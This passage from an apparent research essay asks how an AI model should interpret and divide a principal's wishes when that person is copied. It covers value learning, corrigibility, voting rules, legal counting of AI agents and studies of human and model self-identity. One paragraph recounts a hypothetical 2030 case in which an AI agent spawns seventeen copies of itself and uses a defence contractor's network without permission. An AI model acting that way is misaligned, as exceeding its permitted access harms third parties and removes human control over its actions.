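The asterisk marks a word whose reference depends on who is thinking it, and f is some test that humans pass.

Goetz finds the de re reading implausible, because it would mean that people had looked over all the species on Earth and happened to pick their own. The de dicto reading also needs some coincidence, since people care about many different things and the test for each would have to keep picking out humans. It is also unstable, because an AI might pass the test better than humans do and conclude that AIs should replace them. The de se reading needs no coincidence and is what evolution would lead us to expect, but an AI that adopted it would care about AIs.

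We could try to fix this by replacing every "we" in the AI's values with a pointer to humans. Goetz doubts that the result would still be human values. People can reconsider a value or weigh it against another because they remember why they hold it. Many of their reasons are about what is good for *us*. Without those reasons, the AI would have a set of unconnected rules, and Goetz fears it would apply them fanatically. He suggests that an AI may not be able to truly have human values unless people accept it as human, but he leaves the question open.

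His objection to the de re reading is about how humans got their values. It doesn't show that an assistant can't care about humans de re, because that would be no coincidence if the assistant's designers had chosen it. An assistant can believe that Mara wants relief because the pain is hers, and simply want relief for Mara.

Goetz is more convincing when he says that an assistant needs to know *why* people want things. Suppose Mara's successors run on computers. A pointer to the human species might leave them out, although Mara would surely include them in "us". An assistant that had discarded the word "us" could not work this out. An assistant should therefore keep the word and ask what it covers from Mara's point of view.

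### Serving a wish without sharing it

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) discuss a robot that learns from someone's morning behaviour that she wants coffee. The robot shouldn't come to want coffee for itself. They consider this problem easy to fix by giving the robot one permanent goal, to maximise reward *for the human*. It then uses what it learns about her to pursue that goal.

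They model this as a game between a human, H, and a robot, R. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only H knows. In one example, R can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each for H. Each paperclip is worth θ to H, and each staple is worth 1 − θ. If R's average estimate of θ is 0.8, it expects 90 paperclips to be worth 0.8 × 90 = 72 to H and the mixture to be worth 50. It therefore makes paperclips, though it has no use for them itself.

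A learner doesn't have to adopt a preference in order to serve it. People often serve preferences they don't share, as when a vegetarian cooks a steak for a guest, and this should be even easier for R, which has no appetites of its own to set aside. Goetz doubts that a rational agent could understand human values well enough to act on them while keeping them separate from its own. That doubt is more serious for an AI that also wants things for itself.

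Other researchers want the AI to adopt the user's preferences. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) describes a design called physicalist superimitation, in which one agent takes on another's preferences and pursues them more effectively than the original could. The imitation succeeds if it satisfies the *original* agent's preferences, so an AI that adopts a user's wish for coffee need not drink coffee itself. The design, by AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, uses a description of the world from the outside, with the AI as just one part of it, so "Mara has coffee" means the same thing whoever wants it. Adopting a wish is safe once someone has restated it without the "I", but this is hard to do for a person who forks.

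### What the pointer has to carry

A pointer to the principal records whose wish the assistant is serving. The assistant stores "I am free of pain" as a quotation from Mara and works out what the wish requires when "I" refers to her. In terms of centered worlds, the assistant puts Mara at the center, never itself. To keep working after Mara is copied, the pointer must also specify a time, a lineage and a rule for branching.

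The assistant needs to know when the principal expressed the wish, and it needs the lineage, a record of who continues whom and from what moment. Consider Shriya, the AI person whose makers restored her from a March backup. Suppose that in July, before the restoration, she had asked her assistant to book sailing lessons. The request is still on file afterward. Because it is dated July and the restored Shriya descends from the Shriya of March, the assistant can tell that the restored Shriya never made it. It should probably ask her before booking anything.

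The assistant can't establish lineage by interviewing people, since Left and Right both sincerely say they remember being Mara. It has to get that information from whoever did the copying. If someone copies Mara in secret, the assistant's record of her lineage will be missing a branch, but the pointer will still lead to the woman the assistant knows about, and her treatment can go ahead. If the other woman turns up later, the assistant can add her to the record without rewriting Mara's wish.

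The branching rule combines the results for each successor into one result for Mara. Let L be how well the wish turns out with Left at the center, and R how well it turns out with Right at the center. For the house, each is 1 if that woman lives in it alone and 0 if she doesn't. The rule could be to take the larger of L and R, so that one successor is enough. For pain, each could measure how much relief that woman gets, and the rule could be L + R, which gives some credit for treating one woman and more for treating both.

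The assistant is unlikely to learn this rule by watching Mara, because until she forks she would behave the same way under any of the possible rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that it is often better for a human to teach a robot than to act as she would if the robot weren't there, even if she gives up some reward to do so. Mara therefore has a good reason to tell her assistant before noon what she would want in a fork.

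### How formal proposals locate the user

Most formal work on learning people's values takes the user's location for granted. In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define, H is one of the two players, and R observes what she does. If Mara forks, R will observe two people. If it treats both as H, it will see her trying to get the house for Left and also for Right, and may wrongly conclude that she doesn't mind who has it, when both women do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest extending the game to several humans with competing goals, but R would still need to know how many there were.

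*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI models whose overriding goal is to empower "designated human principals" to guide, correct and control them. If Mara is one of these principals, someone has to decide after a fork whether her designation passes to Left, to Right or to both. If Left and Right run on computers, someone may also have to decide whether they count as human.

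June Ku's MetaEthical.AI project goes into more detail about what people's words and thoughts refer to. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes that the AI has unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it. The AI works out each brain's beliefs and values by finding a decision algorithm that matches its causal workings. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, these values are in the brain's own terms, and the AI replaces those terms with what they refer to before it compares people. The order matters for Left and Right, whose wishes for the house match before the replacement and conflict after it. But this method starts from a list of brains, and Mara's brain at eleven doesn't settle which later brain her "I" covers.

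Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, starts with no list of people at all. His model world is a set of cells that change according to fixed rules, and he attributes preferences to patterns of cells. The welfare of a pattern is

U = Σ P(u | pattern at time i) · u(h)

Here h is the whole history of the world, u is a possible utility function, and P is the probability that u is the pattern's utility function. A pattern occupies particular cells, so Left and Right would count as different patterns even if they matched perfectly. Oesterheld explains in a footnote that he also includes the time because otherwise identical patterns in the same place at different times would have the same utility function. None of them could then want something for itself without wanting it for the others.

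This comes close to specifying a center. It also lets the assistant act when it is unsure which branching rule Mara had in mind, by weighting each rule by its probability. But if nothing in Mara's brain bears on forks, her brain is equally good evidence for every rule, and the probabilities depend entirely on what the assistant assumed beforehand. Oesterheld suggests assuming that simpler utility functions are more likely. Mara's house would then go to whoever the simplest rule favoured, but a rule's simplicity is a poor reason to give someone her house.

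Kosoy's design identifies the user from the AI's past. An agent counts as a precursor of the AI if the agent could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. To a first approximation, the user is the precursor with the closest causal links to the AI. The AI serves the preferences the user had before the AI existed, so it gains nothing by changing the user's mind later.

If Mara switched her assistant on at ten, she is a precursor, and her successors are not. (Lewis might object that Left and Right both already existed at ten and could both have left it off.) So the fork can't confuse the assistant about whom it serves. But the assistant also can't respond to anything Left and Right have come to want since. If they set up a new assistant together at one o'clock, and either could have stopped it, both would count as precursors, and it would combine their preferences.

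*a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* (question-answer counterfactual interval) identifies the user by a file. The AI sends the user a question, which is a large file of random text, and she sends back an answer after a day's thought. The AI considers many possible worlds, giving more weight to simpler ones, and looks for the question and answer in each. It then works out what she would have answered if the question had been different. The sketch also gives the AI an observation to help it and the user locate themselves among the possible worlds.

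This method could supply the missing branching rule. The AI could work out how Mara would have answered "If someone copies you, which of your wishes should come true for every successor?", even if nobody ever asked her and the copying happened in her sleep. But it would have to predict her very well, and she would have to remain a single person for the day, because if she were copied while thinking about the question, two people might answer it.

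### When the assistant is copied too

Suppose someone also duplicates Mara's assistant at noon, and instance A goes with Left while instance B goes with Right. If the assistant had stored its principal as "the person I serve", that phrase referred to Mara at eleven. By one o'clock, A may take it to mean Left and B may take it to mean Right. This is the original problem again, but with the assistant's own "I".

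Suppose both women are in pain, and the instances share a log and a stock of two doses. A woman's first dose removes 6 points of pain, and a second removes 2 more.

| What both instances store | What they do | Relief for Left | Relief for Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am free of pain", as their own goal | Each looks after itself | 0 | 0 |
| "Mara is free of pain" | A treats Left and logs "Mara treated"; B reads the log and stops | 6 | 0 |
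| "The only person who continues Mara's mind is free of pain" | Nobody fits, so they do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| "The person I serve is free of pain" | Each tries to get both doses, and A is faster | 8 | 0 |
| Mara's wish, with her lineage and the rule L + R | They give each woman one dose | 6 | 6 |

The goal "Everyone who continues Mara's mind is free of pain" would also have led the instances to treat both women. The advantage of the pointer is that they can use a different rule for the house without changing whom they serve.

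Kosoy's definition of a precursor also keeps the instances serving the same person. Suppose Left starts a third instance at two o'clock. She could have prevented *that instance* from running, but the same program would still have been running elsewhere. She therefore doesn't become a precursor of the program, and all three instances would go on serving Mara.

The instances can share a goal and still coordinate badly. Suppose both use the rule that one successor in the house is enough. If each gives a key to the woman it is with, both women will move in, so neither will live alone. If each picks a woman at random, they will agree only half the time. If both follow the policy "give the key to the woman in the left-hand room", they will always agree, because the policy doesn't mention the instance that is following it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that coordination problems arise when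 several pairs of policies are equally good, and leave the matter for future work. Here the original assistant could choose a policy before noon, although Right may want a reason for the choice.

Left and Right will also make new requests, and each needs its own pointer. If Left asks for the house at one o'clock, both instances should record this as Left's wish, even though B spends its time with Right. Whether her request overrides what Mara said is a separate question about authority.

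The instances should also share what they learn about Mara's original wishes. Suppose both start out thinking it equally likely that she wanted to be the novel's sole author or only wanted to keep ghostwriters away. Left tells A that she remembers wanting to be the sole author, and A thinks Left is three times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. Right tells B that she remembers only worrying about ghostwriters, which is equally strong evidence the other way. A is now 75% confident that Mara wanted to be the sole author, while B is 75% confident that she didn't. If they tell each other what they heard, both will return to 50% and see that they need to ask more questions before either woman writes the ending.

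## Dividing goods and authority among several successors

By one o'clock Mara's assistant knows what Left and Right each want, but it can't always satisfy both. How it should divide things depends on whether Left and Right have one claim each or must share the single claim Mara had that morning. There is a similar problem about who may give the assistant orders.

The number of claims hardly matters for some preferences. We can call a preference shareable if both successors can have it satisfied, and exclusive if only one can. Mara's wish for a clean river is shareable, and so is her wish to be free from pain, at least while there is enough medicine for both successors. Her wishes about the house and the novel are exclusive.

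Successors who run on computers might face fewer conflicts, because virtual goods are cheap. Shulman and Bostrom note that human housing tends to cost more than the virtual goods that would meet a digital mind's equivalent needs. If Mara's house were a program, the assistant could copy it, though Mara might still want the original.

Copying can also turn a shareable good into something people compete over. Suppose Mara earns her living from a method of restoring paintings that only she knows. After noon, Left and Right both know it, and if Left publishes it, Right loses her income too. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that, to protect investment in training AI, individual AI instances may need limits on selling valuable intellectual property that they embody. Such a limit on Left would also protect Right's income.

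### The house in numbers

Suppose living alone in the house is worth 10 to either woman, sharing it is worth 2 to each, and being shut out is worth 0.

| Arrangement | One woman | The other woman | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both move in | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A lottery | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Priority for the original body | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A lottery in which the winner pays the loser 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

If Mara agrees to a fair lottery at eleven, each successor can expect ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, which is much better than 2. But if Right loses, she has nothing and could get 2 by moving in anyway. Left would then lose 8.

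Shulman and Bostrom discuss a similar difficulty between humans and digital minds. A compromise may appeal to both sides in advance, but we also need to ask whether enforcing it later is permissible. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether we would endorse the same arrangement among non-digital minds in a similar position. If two sisters drew lots for a house, most of us would expect the loser to stay out. But each sister would have agreed for herself, whereas Mara agreed on behalf of two women who could not yet speak separately.

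The assistant can avoid this objection by holding the draw after noon. At one o'clock each woman can compare a one-in-two chance of getting the house with sharing it, and even a selfish woman would choose the lottery. A loser who backed out would then be breaking her own agreement as well as Mara's. The later draw also works if Noonan is right that nobody can have a one-in-two expectation before the fork.

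Compensating the loser would be better still. If the winner pays her an amount worth t to both of them, the winner ends up with 10 − t and the loser with t. If t is between 2 and 8, both do better than they would by sharing. If the payment is 3 and the loser forfeits it by moving in, she has a selfish reason to stay out.

Giving priority to the original body can't settle Mara's case, because Left and Right both woke up in new bodies. If Left had kept the old one, the rule would be easy to apply, and it would stop an enemy from endangering Mara's home by secretly copying her. But Right would remember buying the house just as well as Left. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came to exist. They add that equal status does not always require equal treatment, so their principle doesn't rule out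 giving priority to the original body. But the rule would give bad results in Parfit's Branch Line case, where the man in the original body has days to live and his Replica has forty years.

Mara could also choose one of these arrangements at eleven and tell the assistant to carry it out. Bostrom and Shulman imagine "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce agreements too dependent on judgment for an ordinary contract. They are less sure that AI would help people reach agreements, but Mara can do that part alone. Her difficulty is that she can't be sure both successors will keep the agreement.

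### When one side multiplies

Suppose Mara and her brother Ben are about to divide some money equally per head. Each would get 1/2. If Mara becomes nine people before the division, her nine successors together get 9/10 and Ben gets 1/10. In general, n successors together get n/(n + 1) of the money.

Each of the nine successors gets only 1/10 of the money, much less than Mara would have had without copying herself. So copying herself wouldn't appeal to Mara unless she cared about her successors' total or they could merge again. If they could merge, she might become nine people, collect nine shares, and then become one person with 9/10 of the money.

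Shulman and Bostrom raise the same worry about a universal basic income. If digital minds reproduced quickly and each had an equal claim, the equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to live. They compare this to humans being able to make a baby every few minutes from garden debris, which society would probably limit, for example by requiring parents to post a bond that covers a child's needs. They also suggest that someone who duplicates herself might have to share her voting power with her copies.

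*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for not clearly distinguishing two ways digital minds could outweigh humans. One digital mind might get more out of a resource than any human could, or many digital minds might outweigh humans only because there are so many of them. Mara's successors are an example of the second case. None of them needs the money more than Ben does, so their claim to 9/10 of it depends entirely on counting them as nine.

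### Three ways to count

The assistant could give one claim to each instance or one to the whole lineage, meaning everyone who continues Mara's mind. It could also let the number of claims grow as the successors diverge. A simple formula is 1 + (n − 1)d, where n is the number of successors and d measures how different they are, from 0 for exact copies to 1 for people as different as strangers. If d is ¼, Mara's nine successors have 1 + 8 × ¼ = 3 claims against Ben's one.

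| Rule | Mara's side | Each successor | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim per instance | 9/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| One claim per lineage | 1/2 | 1/18 | 1/2 |
| Weight by divergence, with d = ¼ | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/4 |

Counting instances hurts Ben and any successor who doesn't copy herself. If Left copies herself before a lottery for the house, for example, Right is less likely to win.

Counting by lineage removes the incentive to multiply, but it still shrinks the shares of people who never chose to be copied. If someone secretly makes eight copies of Mara, the woman her friends know keeps only a ninth of Mara's share. If a later fork divides only the claim of the person who forked, Right keeps 1/4 of the money when Left becomes eight, and each of the eight gets 1/32. That seems fair, since all eight remember deciding to fork, but two women who are equally like Mara can then get very different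 amounts.

Weighting by divergence fits the idea that exact copies have the same interests. But like Hendrycks's formula, it gives too little weight to the pain of near-identical copies. It also gives Mara's successors a reason to delay the division until they have diverged, and Ben a reason to hurry it.

No single rule seems right for everything. The assistant should count the pain of every woman who is suffering. But Mara had only one claim to the money she was due before the fork, so her successors together shouldn't get more of it at Ben's expense because she forked. Left should keep what she earns after noon.

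### Voting when nobody knows who is a copy

To count by lineage, the assistant has to know who came from whom. Researchers who study online voting have looked at what is possible without this knowledge, because one person can easily vote under several names online.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, call a rule false-name-proof if nobody gains by casting the same ballot again under another name. A rule satisfies participation if nobody does worse by voting than by not voting. Together, these conditions imply that a duplicate ballot doesn't change the result. Suppose Left votes and her copy casts the same ballot. The extra ballot can't produce a result Left likes better, because the rule is false-name-proof, or one her copy likes less, because the rule satisfies participation. Since they rank the options identically and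 without ties, the result must stay the same.

Nine copies who agree therefore have no more influence than one, but unfortunately neither do nine strangers who agree. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer shows that if such a rule treats all options alike and also resists extra ballots that differ from the first, it can respond to voters only in a very limited way. With some fixed probability, the rule picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and picks the one that every voter prefers, or flips a coin if the voters disagree. So if 999 people want to keep a park and one wants to sell it, the outcome is a coin flip.

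Bonifacio and Fioravanti show that no rule without randomness can satisfy both of their conditions and treat all options alike. For example, Left might vote to sell something and Ben to keep it. If we swap the options on both ballots, we get the same two ballots with the voters exchanged. A rule that ignores voters' names must then give the same result, but a rule that treats the options alike must give the opposite one.

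In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) study elections in which extra votes cost something. With two options, as the population grows, the most responsive rule that still deters duplicate votes becomes almost certain to pick the majority's choice. For digital minds, an extra vote may cost only as much as running another copy. Shulman and Bostrom's bond would raise that cost.

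Another approach is to vote on each item separately and include it if at least one person votes for it, or only if everyone does. Both versions resist duplicate ballots, and they resemble the weak and strong readings of Mara's wishes. They work when the value of each item doesn't depend on the others. Bonifacio and Fioravanti give the example of a hiring committee that would gladly hire either of two brilliant professors but expects chaos if it hires both. If voters may have preferences like that, no rule can resist duplicates and also have four other desirable properties, which include never penalising people for voting. Mara's preference about the house has the same structure, since she would be happy for either successor to live there but not both.

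### Seventeen copies of Claude

A court may have to count copies before it can decide whom to hold responsible. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in 2030 in which an AI agent, a future version of Anthropic's Claude, offers to speed up someone's internet connection. It spawns seventeen copies of itself and works with AI systems from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission.

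Arbel and colleagues distinguish identifying the human behind an action from identifying the AI agent that decided on it. To identify AI agents, they propose looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. Seventeen AI instances could count as one agent if they all shared one set of goals, or as seventeen agents if each had its own.

Whether the law should treat two people as one agent or two can depend on what they want. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame whenever Betty does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law should treat them as two agents. But if both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes and take the punishment. To deter them, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

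By this standard, whether Left and Right count as one agent or two depends on the preference. They are one agent when they work to clean up the river, but two when it comes to the house, because each has what Arbel and colleagues call an indexical goal, one that counts as achieved only if the agent herself achieves it. But their method is meant for liability, and we can know that there are two agents to deter without knowing how much of the house each should get.

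They also concede that coherent bundles are very hard to find in a swarm. Their main proposal, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, doesn't require finding them. An A-corp would be a legal entity that humans own and AIs run, and it could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Only an AI with the company's digital certificate could act for it. An AI with different goals could waste or steal the company's resources, so the AIs in charge would have reason to share control only with others that had the same goals. Companies that chose badly would tend to run out of money, so the survivors should each behave like a single agent.

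If a similar company owned Mara's house, Ben would have only one party to deal with, however often she forked. But Left and Right have different goals for the house, so whoever held the certificate would have a reason to exclude the other. The women would still need an agreement about who controls the company.

### Sending a delegate

A living person who never forks may also have partial copies working for her, such as AI personality clones that imitate her character and memories. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, reports that agents built from interviews can reproduce people's survey answers with a substantial fraction of the consistency people show when they retake the survey. Brunet also describes a more limited clone, called a delegate, which has a particular task and a short lifespan and leaves a brief "testament" when it ends.

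Suppose Mara sends a delegate to negotiate with a publisher for a week. It would be odd to give the delegate a share of Ben's money, so a rule of one claim per instance needs a minimum standard for what counts as an instance. The delegate also shouldn't be able to give Mara's assistant orders outside the negotiation, so the assistant could treat the testament as a report. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, has a similar rule: a Claude instance that directs other instances should treat the results they send back as information and not as instructions.

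Mara may find it hard to judge whether the delegate represented her well. Brunet argues that over long periods a good clone should match the range of ways a person might respond, but need not make the exact choice that person would have made. A faithful delegate might therefore still agree to a deal that Mara dislikes, so it would be safer to limit in advance what the delegate can sign.

A delegate that ran for years would be harder to distinguish from a successor. Brunet points out that copying a life in progress, unlike copying a state, forks it. As the delegate gained its own experiences and commitments, ending it with a testament would seem more like a death than like completing a task.

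### Who may give the orders

Suppose Left tells the assistant to sell Mara's piano and Right tells it not to. AI developers have published rules for conflicting instructions, but these mainly concern people in different roles. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses a "chain of command" to reconcile instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions may come from OpenAI, developers or users, each with a level of authority. If Left and Right are both users, ranking them by role gives them equal authority.

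Anthropic similarly divides Claude's principals into Anthropic itself, operators who build products with Claude, and users, according to their role in the conversation. It discusses cases where one person has two roles, such as a developer who is both operator and user, and cases where one Claude instance acts as operator or user for others. Neither kind of case resolves what Claude should do when the person it serves has been copied, although Anthropic does ask Claude to use discernment when roles are unclear.

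Anthropic's principle that users have a right to decide matters within their own lives would still help. Left should be able to decide about her own medical treatment without asking Right. But Mara owned the piano before the fork, so neither woman can claim that the decision about it is hers alone.

Mara's standing instructions that suit both women, such as paying the gardener, should normally continue. If she set up the assistant as its operator, her instructions would usually have priority over what Left and Right ask for as users, which could help preserve an agreement she made in advance. But both women remember her password, so either could log in as the operator and change those instructions.

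Following the latest instruction would be worse, because the women could keep reversing each other's instructions. If they ran on computers, the one on faster hardware could always give the final instruction. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones.

For shared property, the assistant could require both Left and Right to agree before doing anything irreversible, and let either of them pause a plan. Anthropic wants Claude to stop when Anthropic genuinely tells it to, partly because stopping is rarely harmful. That reasoning supports a right to pause, but delay isn't always harmless. If Left is already living in the house, a pause gives her what she wants. If she needs urgent surgery, waiting for Right's consent could kill her, so Right should have no veto over it.

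Vetoes also become less practical as the number of successors grows. If each has an independent 10% chance of objecting to a plan, two successors will both allow it 81% of the time, but nine will all allow it only 39% of the time. Close copies would probably agree more often.

If Left and Right can't agree, the assistant might want to ask Mara herself. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states of a digital mind could approve or veto later changes to that mind. Similarly, someone could restore Mara from a recording made at eleven and ask her to judge. She would understand both women well, but she would also want to live in the house, so there would be three claimants. A delegate that knew what Mara wanted without wanting those things for itself might be a better judge.

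Separate instances of the assistant could also negotiate for the two women. Anthropic allows one Claude instance to bargain with another that represents someone else. Each should be honest and considerate to the other side without representing its interests. The two instances could no longer share everything they learn, because Right's instance would then know the lowest payment Left would accept to give up the house. They could still share evidence about what Mara originally wanted.

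If Left and Right later merge, the assistant will have one principal again, but she will remember giving it contradictory orders. It should suspend those orders and ask her what she wants now, since the latest order may only reflect which woman spoke last. Any debt between Left and Right disappears when they become one person, but their promises to other people remain. If Left promised the piano to Ben and Right promised it to a neighbour, the merged woman has made both promises and can keep only one.

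## What people and language models count as themselves after copying

Much of the assistant's work would be easier if Mara's "I" already had a settled meaning for forks, because the assistant could then find out which branching rule she had been using instead of choosing one for her. Her behaviour before noon won't reveal the rule, but the assistant could look at what other people say about being copied. If nearly everyone agreed, the assistant could reasonably assume that Mara did too.

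Researchers have now put such cases to more than three thousand people, and they have begun to ask language models as well.

### One man on two planets

*Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, by Weaver and Turri, describes six online experiments, each with 100 to 154 US residents. In the first, participants read about a man called Derek who stepped into a "quantum teletransporter" on Earth. Some read that a figure stepped out on Venus and hugged Derek's wife. Others read that a second figure also stepped out on Mars, at the same moment, and hugged Derek's mother. In both versions, Derek's house on Earth was then empty.

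Of those who read about two figures, 70% said that Derek had hugged both women. That answer breaks the rule that a person can be in only one place at a time, which many philosophers consider part of our concept of a person. But when then asked where Derek was, only 56% ticked both planets.

Weaver and Turri then tested what was producing this answer. When surgeons put half of Derek's brain into each of two new bodies, 73% said he had hugged both women. When the story replaced the affectionate greetings with Derek fetching things he had left behind, 78% said he had fetched both. In another experiment, the two men stayed on their planets for a second, an hour or a week, and 80% gave the same answer regardless of the length of the stay. When the men's weights changed during the week, 77% still gave it, even if one man gained five pounds and the other lost five.

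Identity is transitive, so if Derek is both the man on Venus and the man on Mars, then the man on Venus is the man on Mars. Participants who said that both men are Derek would contradict themselves only if they also said that the men are two different people. Many seem to have accepted that they are the same person. In the experiment with the different lengths of stay, 82% agreed at least somewhat that the same person had fetched Derek's shirt from one planet and his trousers from the other. They may think that Derek is one man with two bodies, a view that Parfit rejected but that is consistent with the transitivity of identity.

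If Left and Right are one person, then Mara lives alone in her house even when both of them move in. Few people would accept that, and neither Left nor Right would feel that she had got what she wanted. So perhaps the participants hadn't thought through what "both" implies, or didn't mean that the two men were strictly the same person.

### When the original is still there

*Is Personal Identity Intransitive?* (De Freitas and Rips, 2024) argues that people do think of a person as a single individual, whatever they say about Derek. In the first experiment, 350 people imagined that scientists had made a perfect copy of them. In some versions, the scientists then killed the original. Some versions also described what it was like to wake up as the copy. Participants then said whether "you" at the end was the original, the copy, both or neither.

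When the original survived and the story didn't describe the copy's experience, 87% chose the original and the other 13% chose both. Killing the original raised the share who chose the copy from 15% to 24%. Describing the copy's experience had a larger effect, raising that share from 6% to 33%.

In another experiment, 176 people answered the question after reading that the original had died, and again after reading that the scientists had brought the original back to life. The share who chose the copy fell from 32% to 16%. De Freitas and Rips see this as evidence that the original and the copy compete for a single identity, much as in Nozick's closest-continuer theory. But of the people who had first chosen the copy, 41% switched to "both" and only 23% to the original, so the results also seem to support the opposing view that both can be the same person.

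If Left had kept Mara's old body, these results would suggest that most people expect "I" to stay with it. They also suggest that many people have no firm view for an assistant to discover, since a few sentences about waking up as the copy changed their answers. According to *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*, the philosopher Bernard Williams predicted a similar instability, with people siding with psychological continuity in one thought experiment and bodily continuity in another.

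### Practical commitments

De Freitas and Rips then returned to a case like Mara's, in which the original body disappears and neither successor has a better claim. They gave 269 people a version of the Derek story. One group had to say who Derek was at the end. The other read that both men went back to Derek's house that evening, and had to say who could get into bed with his wife.

De Freitas and Rips expected people to be more hesitant about saying "both" once they saw what it meant in practice. The share who said "both" fell only from 62% to 57%, and it was still the most common answer. Participants could answer "I am not sure" but not "neither". Someone could also think that both men are Derek and still think that his wife should decide, so the question isn't purely about identity.

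De Freitas and Rips also mention an earlier study in which two women, Jane and Anne, swap brains. Participants had to say whether Jane's mind or her body could use the gym membership she had paid for, and most said both. People seem willing to let more than one person hold the same claim when little is lost by sharing, as when a gym admits one more person. None of these experiments asked about an exclusive good like Mara's house.

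In the last experiment, 208 people imagined that they themselves had stepped out at two houses. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average agreement that they existed at both houses at once was 71. It was 78 among those who had first tried to imagine being at both. But when those people chose a picture of what they had managed to imagine, only 26% chose two separate consciousnesses. The rest chose a single consciousness that saw a split screen, flipped between the houses or saw one scene laid over the other.

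De Freitas and Rips conclude that people say "both" without being able to represent themselves as two individuals. Even if that's true, they could still mean it. As De Freitas and Rips point out, people can accept that a fourth dimension exists without being able to picture it. And the participants who had imagined a single consciousness agreed with "both" slightly more than those who had imagined two.

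### Dividing money before the split

Asking people to divide money gets closer to what an assistant needs to know. Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, told participants that a hyperspace accident was about to split them into two people. The participant's body, personality, memories, friends and possessions would each go to only one of the two. Whatever the other person lacked would come from a random person of the same age and gender. In one study, participants divided $100,000 of compensation between the two before the split. In the other, they judged who should receive an inheritance.

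Across the two studies, with 1,525 participants in total, most people based their decisions on memory and personality, and gave some weight to the body and social relations. Many also said the original person was both successors.

These choices are about what should happen to each successor, so they are better evidence of preferences than answers to "who is Derek?" But an assistant couldn't work out someone's branching rule from how she divided the money because, as Woike and colleagues point out, a person who thinks neither successor is closer to her than a stranger might split it equally to be fair. The successors in the study also differ from each other, so the results are more relevant to a fork in which Right loses some of Mara's memories than to one that produces two exact copies.

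The design follows Nozick, who thought people can weigh memory, body and everything else differently, and that each person's own weights help determine who she really is. If he was right, the assistant couldn't learn what Mara's "I" covers by surveying other people. It would need to know Mara's weights, and even those wouldn't help if Left and Right were exactly alike.

The phrase "same person" is also ambiguous. *One—But Not the Same* discusses a man in boyhood and in old age. We can doubt that he is still the "same person" in one sense while calling both the boy and the old man "he", which treats them as one individual. So when participants say that both men are Derek, they might only mean that each has everything that made Derek who he was, and Parfit could agree with that.

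Calling two successors "me" is a judgment about identity, not a preference. Before being copied, a woman could sincerely say that both successors will be her, then wake up as one of them and want the house for herself. We can't check whether people would do this, because nobody has ever been copied, but language models are easier to copy.

### Where an AI might draw the line

Pando, an aspen grove in Utah, has around 47,000 genetically identical trunks that grow from one root system. Someone who wants timber will count the trunks, while someone who studies genes may count a single organism. If the owner told a forester to "protect the tree", the forester would have to ask whether she meant one trunk or the whole grove.

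It is similarly unclear what an AI model's "I" refers to. One set of weights can run thousands of conversations at once, and its developer may already be training a successor. The best answer may depend on why we are asking, as it may when we count agents for legal purposes.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, credit Raymond Douglas and colleagues with setting out the main things a model might identify with: a single instance, its weights, its character, its whole family of versions, all its running instances together, or the model plus its tools and memory. Douglas and colleagues argue that this choice can affect a model's behaviour as much as changing its goals can.

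In one of their experiments, they gave 13 models one of these identities in a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, and asked each model how it would feel about switching to the others. On average, models given any of the six identities preferred to keep it at least 75% of the time. When the prompt only told them they were an AI assistant, they preferred to switch 84% of the time, and 11 of the 13 liked the character identity best. This varied by model, and GPT-5.2 never chose to keep the identity of all its running instances together.

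A follow-up experiment gave five models self-contradictory identities. For example, a prompt might tell a model that it was one distributed mind and also that nothing passed between its parts. In 36 of 48 set-ups, models that started with a contradictory identity still rated it above every alternative on average. This result was mostly because of GPT-4o and Grok 4.3. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions, though it sometimes explained them away. An assistant should therefore treat an AI principal's statement that a description of itself is right as weak evidence for that description.

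### Training a model to say what it is

Hao and Ho changed the models themselves, using fine-tuning, or further training on examples. They took five models with publicly available weights and trained separate versions of each to identify with one of five things:

- **Weights:** the exact trained numbers, wherever they run.
- **Instance:** one running process and its current context.
- **Family:** every version in the model's series.
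- **Goal:** the outcome it is working towards, whichever system pursues it.
- **Preferences:** its stable dispositions, whichever system has them.

For each of these, Hao and Ho used 1,200 short questions and answers about what the model is and when it would end. They filtered out anything that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgment. For instance, a model could learn that it would end when its process stopped, but not that this would be bad.

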